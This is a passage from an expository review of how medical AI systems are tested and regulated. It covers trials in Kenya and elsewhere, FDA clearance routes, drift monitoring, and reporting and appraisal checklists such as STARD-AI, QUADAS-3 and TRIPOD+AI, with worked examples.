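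A cheaper study that relied only on reviewing written notes would have found a larger benefit. Three academic doctors reviewed the notes for 59 of the patients, with two doctors assessing each patient. They judged that the advice cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had met the same patients put the reduction at 4 points, which could be chance. Much of the disagreement seems to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the academic doctors valued the extra care more. The academic doctors may have understood the long-term risks better, or the physicians may have known that a particular patient wouldn't keep taking the tablets. The researchers chose these 59 patients because their ratings were unusual, so neither figure applies to all the patients.

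The study also couldn't measure whether the advice affected recovery, because the physicians treated every patient without using it. Every patient had one plan from before the advice and one from after it, and the study randomized only the order in which the physicians read them. The model was an old one, listed in the AEA RCT Registry as a September 2024 version of OpenAI's o1-mini. A current model would probably give better advice, but that wouldn't make workers' satisfaction a better guide to the advice's quality.

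### Better notes and similar outcomes in Kenya

A Kenyan trial did let the advice affect treatment. It took place in clinics belonging to Penda Health, a private network that had already tried a nearly identical tool on about 40,000 visits. According to Handler's summary, that earlier study found fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. The later trial, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether patients did better.

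A trial in Kenya randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without advice from GPT-4o. It randomised officers rather than patients because officers could have applied what they learned from the advice to patients assigned to care without it. The researchers followed 9,347 patients for 14 days.

Expert reviewers thought that officers with the model wrote better notes. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the model, and those of an appropriate treatment plan 1.71 times. But treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the model group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the model (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment reversed the direction because the two groups were unevenly distributed across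 clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 1,088 patients to the model group and 401 to the other. A large benefit therefore seems unlikely, though a small one is possible.

The advice seems to have been sound. Reviewers judged it safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of the 1,000 serious alerts they checked. The officers followed it fully in only 20% of those cases and ignored it in 23%. A more accurate model would not by itself make officers follow the advice. Most patients with minor illnesses also recover whatever the officer does, which leaves little room to improve outcomes within two weeks. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions.

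### What clearance establishes

Few AI products go through trials like these before hospitals can buy them. In the United States, most reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, known as the predicate. Roughly, this means that it has the same intended use and that any differences in technology don't make it less safe or effective. The requirements are stricter for De Novo, the route for new kinds of device with no predicate, and for premarket approval, the route for the riskiest devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports that 668 of the 691 AI devices on the FDA's list by 2023 had come through 510(k).

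Suppose company A gets clearance for software that finds lung nodules, after testing it on 300 stored scans. Company B shows that its software performs as well as A's, and company C compares its own with B's. All three studies may be honest and competent. But if nobody checked whether A's software benefits patients, the comparisons can't show whether B's or C's does. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 22.8% of AI devices for bones and joints reported no clinical testing and relied on their similarity to a predicate.

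Regulatory clearance allows a company to sell a product for a stated use. A hospital wants to know whether buying the product will help its patients, which depends on the hospital's staff, waiting lists and current practice. For some products, clearance is enough. Software that measures the angle of a joint on an X-ray probably doesn't need a trial with deaths as the outcome, but software used to decide which patients' scans get a second reader does need a trial like MASAI.

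### Counting the trials behind cleared devices

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025.

| | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised by the FDA | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted on the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
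| Linked to a peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on patient-centred outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

Patient-centred outcomes here include death, serious illness, quality of life and the ability to carry out daily activities. Of the 34 trials, 28 used accuracy or another stand-in for these outcomes as their main outcome, and 25 had about 500 participants or fewer. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34. All 34 trials are described as prospective in the paper's abstract, but four are listed as retrospective in its table.

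The method cannot fully support the title. The researchers found trials mainly by collecting the registration numbers in the FDA's summaries of cleared devices, so they could easily have missed a trial that began after clearance or that the summary didn't mention. MASAI seems to be missing from the 34 trials, although it is on the same American trial registry and tested Transpara, an FDA-cleared product. The table lists no trial held in a single country outside the United States, although one trial's location is unknown.

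Other counts are higher. MedTech Dive reported on a 2024 study that found 148 devices with prospective validation, 22 of them in randomised trials. Hayes (2025), in *Study*, described another study in which 505 of 903 devices had some clinical performance study at the time of clearance. These counts measure different things, and most such evidence concerns accuracy. So 34 is the number of devices for which one search found a registered trial, and 3 is the minimum number with patient-centred evidence. Ten times that minimum would still be only 2.2% of the total.

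Abulibdeh and colleagues didn't sort the devices by risk, so their figures don't show how many of the other 98% needed an outcome trial. They also didn't compare them with devices that don't use AI, many of which reach the market by the same route. Their argument about incentives is stronger. Investors reward clearance, and insurers may pay for a cleared product whether or not it helps anyone, so a company that runs a long trial takes a financial risk for little return.

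They propose that companies run trials with at least 2,000 patients after clearance. That minimum would be too small for many uses. If treatment fails in 2% of patients, as in Kenya, a trial of 2,000 would have a good chance of detecting a benefit only if the model cut failures to about 0.6%. Detecting a cut to 1.5% would take about 21,600 patients, and more if researchers randomised clinicians instead of patients.

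### Rules on test data, updates and monitoring

Regulators ask for more than similarity to an earlier product, but as of December 2026 much of what they ask for is advisory. In October 2021, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published joint, nonbinding principles that call for test data independent of the training data, study participants who represent the intended patients, and monitoring of models in use. According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, FDA guidance recommends prospective trials without requiring them, even for high-risk technologies.

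Updates are especially difficult because a significant change to a cleared device normally needs a new application. Since the end of 2022, US law has let companies get planned changes authorised in advance. The company describes what it will change, how it will test each new version and what result would stop the release. The FDA issued its final guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024. Handler reported in January 2026 that the FDA had also signalled less oversight of some software that advises clinicians, which leaves more of the checking to developers and hospitals.

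The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 26 May 2021, requires a clinical evaluation before sale and a plan for collecting evidence afterwards. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also requires providers of high-risk systems to train and test them on relevant and sufficiently representative data, and to monitor them in use. The AI Act's requirements don't yet apply to AI in medical devices. The original Act set them to start in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date.

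In Great Britain, stricter rules on monitoring took effect on 16 June 2025. Manufacturers must collect and assess data on how their devices perform in use, and report serious incidents to the regulator. The rules cover all medical devices, including those that use AI.

A hospital can't assume that a product covered by these rules has been tested in a trial with patients like its own. The rules mostly require manufacturers to have evidence and to keep monitoring the product, and leave them considerable freedom over what the evidence measures.

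### Whether trials can keep up with new models

Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that benchmarks should be used only to pick out candidates for testing, never to justify putting a system into use. They want more prospective studies and policies that reward such studies. In one version of the abstract, they write that benchmarks "fundamentally cannot establish deployment readiness", but in the version of the paper listed by the conference, they claim only that benchmarks "often tell us very little" about it.

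The milder claim is easier to defend, since a good test on stored images may be nearly enough for a simple measuring tool. But for a system that works by influencing people, the stronger claim is right. Nobody could have learned from a score that Kenyan officers would ignore a quarter of the serious alerts. Zhang and colleagues also note that some systems with modest benchmark scores have helped patients, which is awkward for their argument. If so, a hospital that tests only the top scorers could discard the most useful product. It would be safer to use the benchmark to exclude clearly weak models and to choose among the rest on other grounds.

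The main objection to trials is that they are slow. Abaluck and colleagues published 16 months after the release of the model version they tested. MASAI took nearly five years from the first woman's screening to the main result, including a two-year wait for interval cancers that more funding could not have shortened. Siddiqi, Mamdani and Celi argue in a 2026 review that conventional randomised trials are too static and slow for AI that keeps changing. The *AMA DiMe Phase 1 Landscape Report* adds that many systems in the published literature no longer resemble those in use.

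This is a serious problem for estimates of a model's accuracy, but less so for what a trial reveals about the conditions in which the model is used. The wait for a CT scan in England and the officers' habit of overriding advice in Kenya remain when a company releases a new version. A hospital can use an old trial to learn where the benefit was lost, even if the model is obsolete.

Trials can also become faster. Researchers can keep a comparison group running and replace the model in the other group as new versions arrive. Before each replacement, they can run the old and new versions on the same cases. If the outputs match for 95% of patients, the update can directly change care only for the other 5%, so researchers need new evidence mainly about those patients. Comparing outputs works better for a model that outputs "normal" or "abnormal" than for a chatbot, whose new wording may persuade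 more people even when the advice is the same.

Not every doubt needs a trial. In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman and colleagues suggest ranking the assumptions that involve people's behaviour or health, and running studies only for those that matter most and lack evidence. A trial may also use a quicker stand-in outcome if earlier research has shown that it predicts the real one. The quality of written notes would have been a poor stand-in in both African studies.

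### Loosening supervision in stages

Regulators can also allow a system's use before a trial and loosen supervision as evidence builds up. Utah had begun a pilot of AI-supported prescribing by January 2026, according to Handler. To see how supervision in a pilot could work, suppose a state lets an AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments.

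A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it took effect. For the next 400 patients, physicians would review the decisions afterwards. They would then check a weekly sample.

The initial checks cover enough prescriptions to catch a common fault. If 3% of prescriptions were unsuitable, the first 100 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. If the physicians found none in the first 500, the true rate would probably be below 0.6%. The weekly sample is a weaker safeguard. If physicians checked 20 prescriptions a week and an update made 1% of prescriptions unsuitable, they would have an 18% chance of seeing one in any given week and would need about 15 weeks to reach a 95% chance.

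This would be a reasonable compromise for acne creams, where most mistakes are mild and reversible, but a bad one for blood thinners, because a patient could be bleeding before anyone reviewed the decision. The scheme would also check only whether a physician agreed with the prescription. Without a comparison group, the state couldn't learn whether patients' skin improved more than it would have after an ordinary visit.

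### How monitoring detects drift

Drift is a change over time in the patients, the data or the outcomes that makes a model less accurate. Siddiqi and colleagues recommend that hospitals track calibration, how well the model ranks patients, changes in the incoming data, and the number of alerts. Some of these measures reveal problems sooner than others. If a laboratory changes its units, the average of the affected input will jump the same day, but a change in the death rate at a given predicted risk shows up only after the deaths have happened.

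Suppose a model predicts 40 deaths a month in a hospital. If the model is accurate, the actual number will fall between about 27 and 53 in most months. A better treatment then cuts deaths by a quarter, to an average of 30, but the model still predicts 40. The first month's count has only about a one in three chance of falling outside the usual range. Over six months, the model predicts 240 deaths and the hospital sees about 180. The usual range for six months is about 209 to 271, so monitoring is almost certain to detect the drift. In a small hospital with four predicted deaths a month, the same drift would take about five years to become that clear.

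Tighter limits would give earlier warnings but more false alarms. Even with the limits used here, each measure will fall outside its range by chance about one month in 20, so a hospital that checks ten measures a month should expect about six false alarms a year. It should decide beforehand how to respond to an alarm. For example, it could check the data feed first, then revalidate the model locally, and suspend the model if patients could come to harm in the meantime. *Recent Advances, Applications and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* (2025) reports that participants in a 2024 symposium suggested making routine tests compulsory for some kinds of system.

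### When treatment changes the evidence

Successful treatment can make a model's PPV, sensitivity and calibration look worse. Suppose 60 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without extra care. The model flags 100 patients, including 40 of those 60, and staff prevent deterioration in 20 of those 40.

| | Staff don't see the flags | Staff act on the flags |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 | 20 |
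| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| PPV | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 50% |

The model's output is identical in both columns. A hospital that suspended any model with a sensitivity below 60% would suspend this one, because the model's success lowered its measured sensitivity.

Monitoring can also overestimate a model's sensitivity. If only flagged patients get a scan, nearly every cancer the hospital finds will be one the model flagged. Measured sensitivity will be close to 100%, because the cancers the model missed won't be counted until the patients who have them fall ill.

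Results from the silent evaluation can serve as a baseline, but they become outdated as patients and treatments change. A more reliable method is to hide the output for a small random share of patients. In a hospital with 20,000 patients a year and the rates above, hiding it for 5% would leave about 60 patients who deteriorate without the model's influence, enough to estimate its sensitivity to within about 12 percentage points. Hiding the output is easy to justify while nobody knows whether the model helps, but much harder once a trial has shown that it saves lives. The hospital may then have to settle for introducing each new version on randomly chosen wards first and comparing them with wards that still have the old one.

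## What reporting and appraisal guidelines ask for

Hospitals learn about most models from published papers. If a paper omits who the patients were or who labelled the images, readers can't tell whether its results apply to them. Reporting guidelines try to prevent this by giving authors a checklist of what to include. Appraisal tools give readers questions about a study's risk of bias, meaning features of the study that could have made its results too high or too low.

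Kachmar, Mikhlin and colleagues (2026), in *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging*, warn that people often confuse complete reporting with sound design. For example, a team might test a model on brain scans from patients whose other scans it used for training, and report this clearly. The reporting is complete, but the accuracy is still inflated. Another team might keep training and test patients separate but forget to mention it, so readers cannot tell that the study is sound. Appraisal tools also cover applicability, which is whether the patients, the test and the reference standard match the reader's question.

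### Which document fits which study

| Type of study | For writing it up | For judging it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a diagnostic AI test | STARD-AI (2025) | QUADAS-3 (February 2026) |
| Development or testing of a prediction model | TRIPOD+AI (2024) | PROBAST+AI (2025) |
| Study of a large language model | TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | QUADAS-3, if the model's answer serves as a diagnostic test |
| AI for medical images | CLAIM (2020, revised 2024), often with STARD-AI or TRIPOD+AI | QUADAS-3 or PROBAST+AI, depending on the type of result |
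| Early use by clinicians with live patients | DECIDE-AI (2022) | Depends on the design |
| Randomised trial of an AI system | CONSORT-AI (2020) | A tool for randomised trials, such as Cochrane's |
| Agreement between raters or repeated measurements | GRRAS (2011) | QAREL or the COSMIN risk-of-bias tool |

A study may need more than one of these. For a model that detects tooth decay on X-rays, Kachmar and colleagues recommend STARD-AI for reporting the accuracy results and CLAIM for describing the model and its development. DECIDE-AI covers safety and human factors, such as whether clinicians understand the output. CONSORT-AI is for reports of trials like those in Kenya and Sweden, and its companion SPIRIT-AI is for the protocols that researchers write beforehand.

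Some studies have no suitable appraisal tool. For example, researchers score a model that outlines teeth by how well its outlines overlap with an expert's, not by sensitivity and specificity, so QUADAS-3 doesn't apply. Kachmar and colleagues suggest describing the strengths and weaknesses of such a study without rating its risk of bias.

The choice of documents is getting confusing. Vinay, Jodalli and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, found 27 AI guidelines from 2020 to 2025, and they list PROBAST+AI as a reporting guideline although it is an appraisal tool. They also rated how rigorously each guideline was developed. STARD-AI and TRIPOD-LLM scored at least 98%, while the 2020 version of CLAIM scored 29%. These ratings need some caution because the rating tool, AGREE II, is meant for guidelines on treating patients.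 For example, Vinay and colleagues faulted TRIPOD+AI for not clearly presenting the options for managing the condition, which no reporting checklist would do.

### STARD-AI, item by item

STARD-AI extends the STARD 2015 checklist for diagnostic studies. Its developers consulted more than 240 people internationally. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* has 40 numbered items, five of which have several parts, so authors fill in 48 lines. *AUDIT-AI*, a protocol for testing software that detects AI-written text, classifies 14 of those lines as new and four as revised. Seven of the items matter most for judging whether a score will hold in a clinic.

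Under item 12, authors state who labelled the data, what experience these annotators had, and whether they labelled it during ordinary care or afterwards. For the study of bowel-preparation photographs, the authors would report that only one of the three raters was an experienced surgeon. The item doesn't require authors to report how often the annotators agreed, so a paper can satisfy it without giving a kappa.

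Under item 15b, authors describe the training, validation, testing and any external evaluation, with the sample size for each. Readers can combine this with the dates and locations under item 9 to spot an "external" test that used later patients from the same hospital. Researchers who test a commercial product may not have this information. *AUDIT-AI*, for example, reports that the vendors don't disclose how they developed their detectors.

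**Reference standard (item 16).** This item, from the 2015 checklist, requires authors to describe the reference standard in enough detail for someone to repeat it, explain why they chose it over the alternatives, and state the cut-offs they used. A team that labelled jaw disease from X-rays instead of three-dimensional scans would have to explain that choice.

**Variability (item 21).** Authors report any analyses of how accuracy varied and say which ones they planned in advance. This item also dates from 2015. It suits comparisons between hospitals, scanners or patient groups.

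**Errors, bias and fairness (item 23).** Authors are asked to describe any analysis of the model's errors and any check for bias "if undertaken", so a team that never checked for bias can leave the item blank. Items 26a and 26b partly make up for this by requiring authors to report the severity of disease in patients who had it and the alternative diagnoses in those who didn't.

**Match to the intended population (item 28).** Authors state whether the target condition is distributed in their data as it would be among the people who will have the test. If half the images in a study of eye tumours were malignant, the authors would have to state that their data don't resemble the cases seen in an ordinary eye clinic, so that readers know not to rely on the reported PPV.

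**Differences in external data (item 29).** Under this item, authors who test a model on an independent dataset assess how that dataset differs from the data used for training and earlier testing. The item doesn't specify a method, so a table of patient characteristics would be enough, although a membership model of the two datasets would describe the differences more fully.

Item 30 requires a published table of the model's results against the reference standard, so that a sceptical reader can recalculate the sensitivity and specificity. The published specificities for the eye melanoma model didn't fit its other figures, and such a table would have made the mistake obvious.

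A paper can include a reporting checklist that is only partly filled in. One study that analysed sound recordings came with a STARD-AI form on which nine lines were blank, including those for sample size, errors and bias, registration, and the availability of data and code. Some of that information may be elsewhere in the paper, but an editor who only checked that a form was attached would have missed the blanks.

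### How QUADAS-3 works

QUADAS-3 is for people who review many diagnostic studies and need to decide how far to trust each result. It replaces QUADAS-2, which dates from 2011. Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues (2026), in *QUADAS-3*, divide the assessment into six phases. A review of AI that detects broken wrists on X-rays might go through them like this:

1. **Define the question.** How accurately does the software detect a fracture in adults who come to an emergency department with an injured wrist?
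2. **Define the ideal test accuracy trial.** Every such adult would have an X-ray, the software would read it with a threshold fixed in advance, and everyone would then have a CT scan, whatever the software had found.
3. **Draw a flow diagram.** It would show how many people entered the study, had each test and appeared in the analysis.
4. **Choose the estimates to assess.** If a study reports results for several conditions, thresholds or groups of patients, the reviewers decide which ones bear on their question.
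5. **Assess risk of bias and applicability.** They compare the real study with the ideal trial.
6. **Make an overall judgement.** They also record their reasons.

The ideal trial gives reviewers a common standard, so two people rating the same study are less likely to compare it with different ideals. It doesn't have to be affordable or even possible. The University of Bristol, where the QUADAS team is based, says the ideal trial should help reviewers assess applicability and focus their judgements about bias.

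The change from judging whole studies to judging single estimates is probably the most useful one for AI research. For example, the study of language models and broken wrists included only patients with fractures, so it is a poor guide to how well the models detect them. But the models also had to say whether each fracture extended into the joint, and the patients were suitable for that estimate because the question arises only when a wrist is broken. A single rating for the whole study would hide this difference.

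QUADAS-3 has four domains, or areas in which bias can arise. Each of these cases would raise a concern in one of them:

| Domain | Example of a problem |
|---|---|
| Participants | A study compares people who have eye melanoma with healthy people |
| Index test | Researchers choose the model's threshold after seeing which patients were ill |
| Target condition | Experts decide who has jaw disease from the same X-ray that the model reads |
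| Analysis | Researchers drop patients whose images the model couldn't read |

Reviewers also judge applicability in every domain except analysis. The analysis domain replaces one called "flow and timing" in QUADAS-2.

Studies that compare two tests, such as a model and a radiologist, need an extension called QUADAS-C. The comparison can be unfair even if each test's accuracy is estimated well, because the model and the radiologist may have read scans from different patients. Kachmar and colleagues looked for the AI version, QUADAS-AI, on 30 September 2026 and found an announcement from 2021 and a protocol from 2024, but no final tool. One review from 2026 nevertheless reported using QUADAS-AI.

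Reviewers still have to use judgement when they apply QUADAS-2. Kachmar and colleagues cite a review of software for tooth decay in which 11 of 42 studies (26%) had a low risk of bias in every QUADAS-2 domain. Another review of tooth-decay software, using a modified version of the tool, rated 19 of 23 studies (83%) as low-risk. The two reviews covered different studies, which may explain some of the gap, but comparing the percentages directly would be unwise because the reviews used different versions of the tool.

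### Prediction models

The TRIPOD+AI checklist has 27 items with 52 parts and applies whether a prediction model is a simple regression or a neural network. Like STARD-AI, it covers the source of the data, the sample size and the differences between the development and test data. Developers must also provide the model itself, or explain how others can access it, and say what users should do when an input is missing or of poor quality. Collins and colleagues state that the checklist "is not a quality appraisal tool". They didn't develop it with large language models in mind, though they think many of its principles apply.

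*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) has 34 questions for judging these studies, 16 about how researchers developed the model and 18 about how they tested it. Both sets cover participants and data sources, predictors, outcomes, and analysis.

With the earlier PROBAST, reviewers rated both a model's development and its test for risk of bias. With PROBAST+AI, they rate development for quality and only the test for risk of bias. The two ratings can differ. For example, a team might build a model from too few patients and handle the missing data badly, and other researchers might then test it properly on thousands of people. Their test would give a trustworthy estimate of how well the model works. The reverse also happens, when a carefully built model has had only a small, biased test.

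Several of the questions would catch problems that have misled hospitals:

- *Were the predictors available at the time the model was intended to be used?* If the database dates blood results too early, they may not have been.
- *Did researchers assess the outcome without using the predictors?* For the first Epic sepsis model under the Sepsis-3 definition, the answer would be no, because antibiotic orders helped determine both the score and who counted as having sepsis.
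- *If there was a correction for class imbalance, did the test use uncorrected data?* Developers sometimes add copies of rare cases to help a model learn. If they also do so in the test data, the predicted risks and the PPV no longer relate to real patients.
- *Is there evidence that the researchers avoided data leakage?* If they shuffled brain-scan slices without keeping each patient's slices together, there isn't.
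- *Did they evaluate performance appropriately?* Moons and colleagues mention calibration and net benefit as well as the model's ability to rank patients, so an AUROC alone wouldn't be enough.

The main difference is that QUADAS-3 is for tests used to detect a condition, while PROBAST+AI is for models that estimate the probability of a current or future condition. An AI system can do both. For example, software might estimate a patient's chance of cancer at 30% and flag every patient above 10% as positive. Kachmar and colleagues would assess each result with its own tool and report the ratings separately.

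### What guidance exists for reporting reliability

The main guidance on reliability is the 2011 Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS). It covers studies in which several people rate the same patients, or one person or instrument measures them repeatedly. The *GRRAS checklist for reporting of studies of reliability and agreement* has 15 items. Researchers using it report how they chose the numbers of raters, patients and repeat measurements, how much time passed between measurements, what information the raters had, and whether they worked independently. They also report how many measurements they actually made, and give estimates of reliability and agreement with their uncertainty. They can choose between kappa, the intraclass correlation and limits of agreement.

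AI researchers can use these items too. The "rater" can be a model, and the "replicate observations" can be repeated runs or photographs. But AI researchers may not think to look for a guideline about raters, and it doesn't mention prompts, model versions or settings. A replacement, GRRAS-COSMIN, is in preparation. *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* (Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues, 2026) describes the review of methods that will inform it. That review excludes data on the reliability of automated systems, so the new version may include little about AI unless its developers bring in other evidence.

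The newer AI guidelines mostly don't fill the gap:

| Guideline | Closest request | Does it cover repeated runs on the same input? |
|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI | Analyses of how accuracy varied (21) and whether outputs are stored and open to audit (40b) | No |
| TRIPOD+AI | Differences in performance between hospitals or countries (12d and 23b) | No |
| CLAIM | A description of the imaging model and its development | Not fully for language models, according to Suh and colleagues |
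| TRIPOD-LLM, with MI-CLEAR-LLM | The number of attempts, how authors combined the results, and how consistent the answers were | Yes, in the list that Suh and colleagues drew from the two |

Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, used the last two guidelines to assess papers in radiology. MI-CLEAR-LLM is a short checklist for studies of language models' accuracy in healthcare. Suh and colleagues explain that earlier guidelines, including CLAIM and TRIPOD+AI, don't fully reflect how these models work, because the same question can get a different answer each time.

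STARD-AI's item on variability in accuracy does not cover repeatability, because accuracy can stay constant while a model's output changes. Suppose a model reads 100 patients' X-rays twice. It is wrong about patients 1 to 10 in the first run and patients 11 to 20 in the second. Its accuracy is 90% both times, so an analysis of accuracy would find no variation, yet 20 patients got conflicting results. The lack of an item on repeatability is awkward in practice. For example, *AUDIT-AI* plans to report the interval between repeated tests under item 27, which is about the time between the index test and the reference standard.

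The appraisal tools have the same gap for prediction models, since none of PROBAST+AI's 34 questions concerns repeatability. For studies of human raters, QAREL and a COSMIN tool exist, but the review protocol *Inter‐Rater Reliability in Pre‐Anaesthetic Airway Assessment* reports that no single tool suited all the studies expected in the review, and describes a plan to adapt GRRAS.

Researchers don't need a new standard to report a model's repeatability well, because existing items cover it if they combine them:

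| What to report | Where the request comes from |
|---|---|
| The software and its version | STARD-AI item 13 |
| The prompt, settings and date of access for a language model | The elements used by Suh and colleagues |
| The number of patients and repeats, planned and actual | GRRAS items 6 and 11 |
| The time between repeats, and whether each was independent | GRRAS items 8 and 9 |
| How unclear answers and refusals counted | STARD-AI item 19 |
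| The statistical method, and the result with its uncertainty | GRRAS items 10 and 13 |
| Whether others can inspect the stored outputs | STARD-AI item 40b |

A paper can report most of this in a few sentences, as in this invented example: "We gave version 3.1 of the model 250 X-rays on 4 May and again on 5 and 6 May, with the same prompt and a new chat each time. We counted refusals as a separate answer. All three answers matched for 225 X-rays (90%, 95% confidence interval 86% to 93%). The supplement contains every answer."

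The choice of cases also matters. *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* warns that choosing only high-quality cases can bias a test set. For example, a model that gives the same answer for 90% of clear X-rays may do so for a much smaller share of blurred ones. The paper suggests additions to GRRAS so that researchers describe how they built their test set.

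### Whether authors follow the guidelines

Suh and colleagues checked 246 radiology studies of language models, published between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the end of 2024. Every study named the model, but only 28% gave the exact version and 41% the full prompts. Only 56 studies (23%) reported how many times the researchers asked each question. Of those, 51 repeated their questions, and 28 (11% of all the studies) also analysed how consistent the answers were.

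They also compared studies from before and after 25 July 2024, when TRIPOD-LLM first appeared online.

| Reported in the paper | Before (124 studies) | After (122 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | 27% | 29% |
| Date of access | 37% | 34% |
| Full prompts | 52% | 30% |
| Number of attempts | 27% | 18% |

Reporting didn't improve, and authors became less likely to publish their full prompts. The other differences in the table could be due to chance. This is weak evidence against the guideline, because the later group covers only about five months and many of its papers were probably finished before the guideline was available.

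Reviews in other specialties have found similar problems. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* found that studies often left out details of the data and prompts, and seldom shared code. None of the eight studies reviewed in *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* gave its prompts in full, and only one referred to a reporting guideline for language models.

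Kachmar and colleagues describe an analysis of studies that cited CLAIM, which found that authors often said they had followed the guideline but didn't supply a completed checklist. Reviewers have also used CLAIM to score papers, which its developers didn't intend. The 2024 version has 44 items, and authors answer each with "yes", "no" or "not applicable". A paper could score 95% by reporting 42 of them and still leave out information a reader needs, such as where the labels came from.

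Poor reporting also makes appraisal harder. Jayakumar, Sounderajah and colleagues (2022), in *Quality assessment standards in artificial intelligence diagnostic accuracy systematic reviews*, examined 48 reviews of diagnostic AI from before 2021. Twelve hadn't assessed the quality of their studies. In the 27 reviews that used QUADAS-2, reviewers rated 57% of studies as having a high or unclear risk of bias in how researchers selected patients. Unclear ratings were often more common than high ones. Among 115 studies of CT, MRI and similar scans, reviewers rated the risk from patient selection as high in 14% and unclear in 47%, meaning they couldn't tell whether the patients were a fair sample.

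McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor (2022), in *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts*, cite research suggesting that reporting guidelines can make reports more complete, especially when authors know about them. A scoring system described in *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) should make it easier to compare reporting across fields and see whether it improves.

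It is much less certain that following a guideline improves the research itself, and none of these studies tested that. Guidelines could plausibly help if researchers read them early enough, because a team that knows it will have to justify its sample size may calculate one before recruiting anyone. If the team reads the guideline only when writing the paper and the study was too small, it can only admit that. Researchers usually measure reliability as part of a larger study, whose design may leave them with too little data, so *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)* recommends settling the design and the statistics before the study begins.

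### Marking an abstract

Many readers see only the abstract, so TRIPOD+AI has a separate 13-item checklist for it. This abstract is invented:

> **Deep learning accurately predicts kidney injury**
>
> Acute kidney injury is common in hospital, and early treatment can prevent lasting damage. We developed KidneyNet, a neural network, using electronic records from our hospital. We randomly divided 41,000 records into a training set (80%) and a test set (20%). KidneyNet predicted kidney injury with an accuracy of 96%. It is ready for use in hospitals and could save many lives.

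| Item | Reported? | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Title | Partly | It names the outcome, but not the patients or the fact that this is a new model |
| 2. Background | Yes | There is a reason to predict kidney injury |
| 3. Objectives | Partly | The authors say they developed a model but don't state the aim of testing it |
| 4. Data sources | Yes | Electronic records from one hospital |
| 5. Eligibility and setting | Partly | The setting is a hospital, but nothing shows which patients were eligible |
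| 6. Outcome | No | There is no definition of kidney injury and no time limit for the prediction |
| 7. Model and internal validation | Partly | It is a neural network with a random split, but the steps in building it are missing |
| 8. Performance measures | Yes | Accuracy, though this is a poor choice |
| 9. Participants and events | Partly | There are 41,000 records, but no number of patients or kidney injuries |
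| 10. Predictors | No | None named |
| 11. Results with confidence intervals | Partly | There is a result but no interval |
| 12. Interpretation | Yes | Present, but the evidence doesn't support it |
| 13. Registration | No | No registration number |

The abstract fully reports four items, partly reports six and omits three. The most serious omission is the number of kidney injuries. If 4% of patients had one, a model that never raised an alarm would also be 96% accurate. Items 8 and 12 show the limits of the checklist, because the abstract gets credit for naming an unsuitable measure and drawing an unjustified conclusion.

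Suppose the authors now fill every gap. They define kidney injury as a set rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood, within 48 hours of admission. They explain that each record is one admission, that some patients had several, and that the predictors were age, blood results and the diagnoses listed at discharge. They also register the study and give these results for the test set:

| | Kidney injury | No kidney injury |
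|---|---|---|
| Model flags the patient | 82 | 82 |
| Model clears the patient | 246 | 7,790 |

The accuracy is still 96%, but the sensitivity is 25% (95% confidence interval about 21% to 30%), so the model misses three-quarters of the kidney injuries. A model that labeled every patient negative would have the same accuracy.

The abstract could now satisfy all 13 items, yet the study would still do badly on PROBAST+AI. The authors split the data by admission, so the same patient could be in both the training and test sets. They didn't report calibration or net benefit. The model also can't work as intended, because nobody knows a patient's discharge diagnoses in the first 48 hours. A careful reader could find that last fault from the complete abstract, but not from the original.
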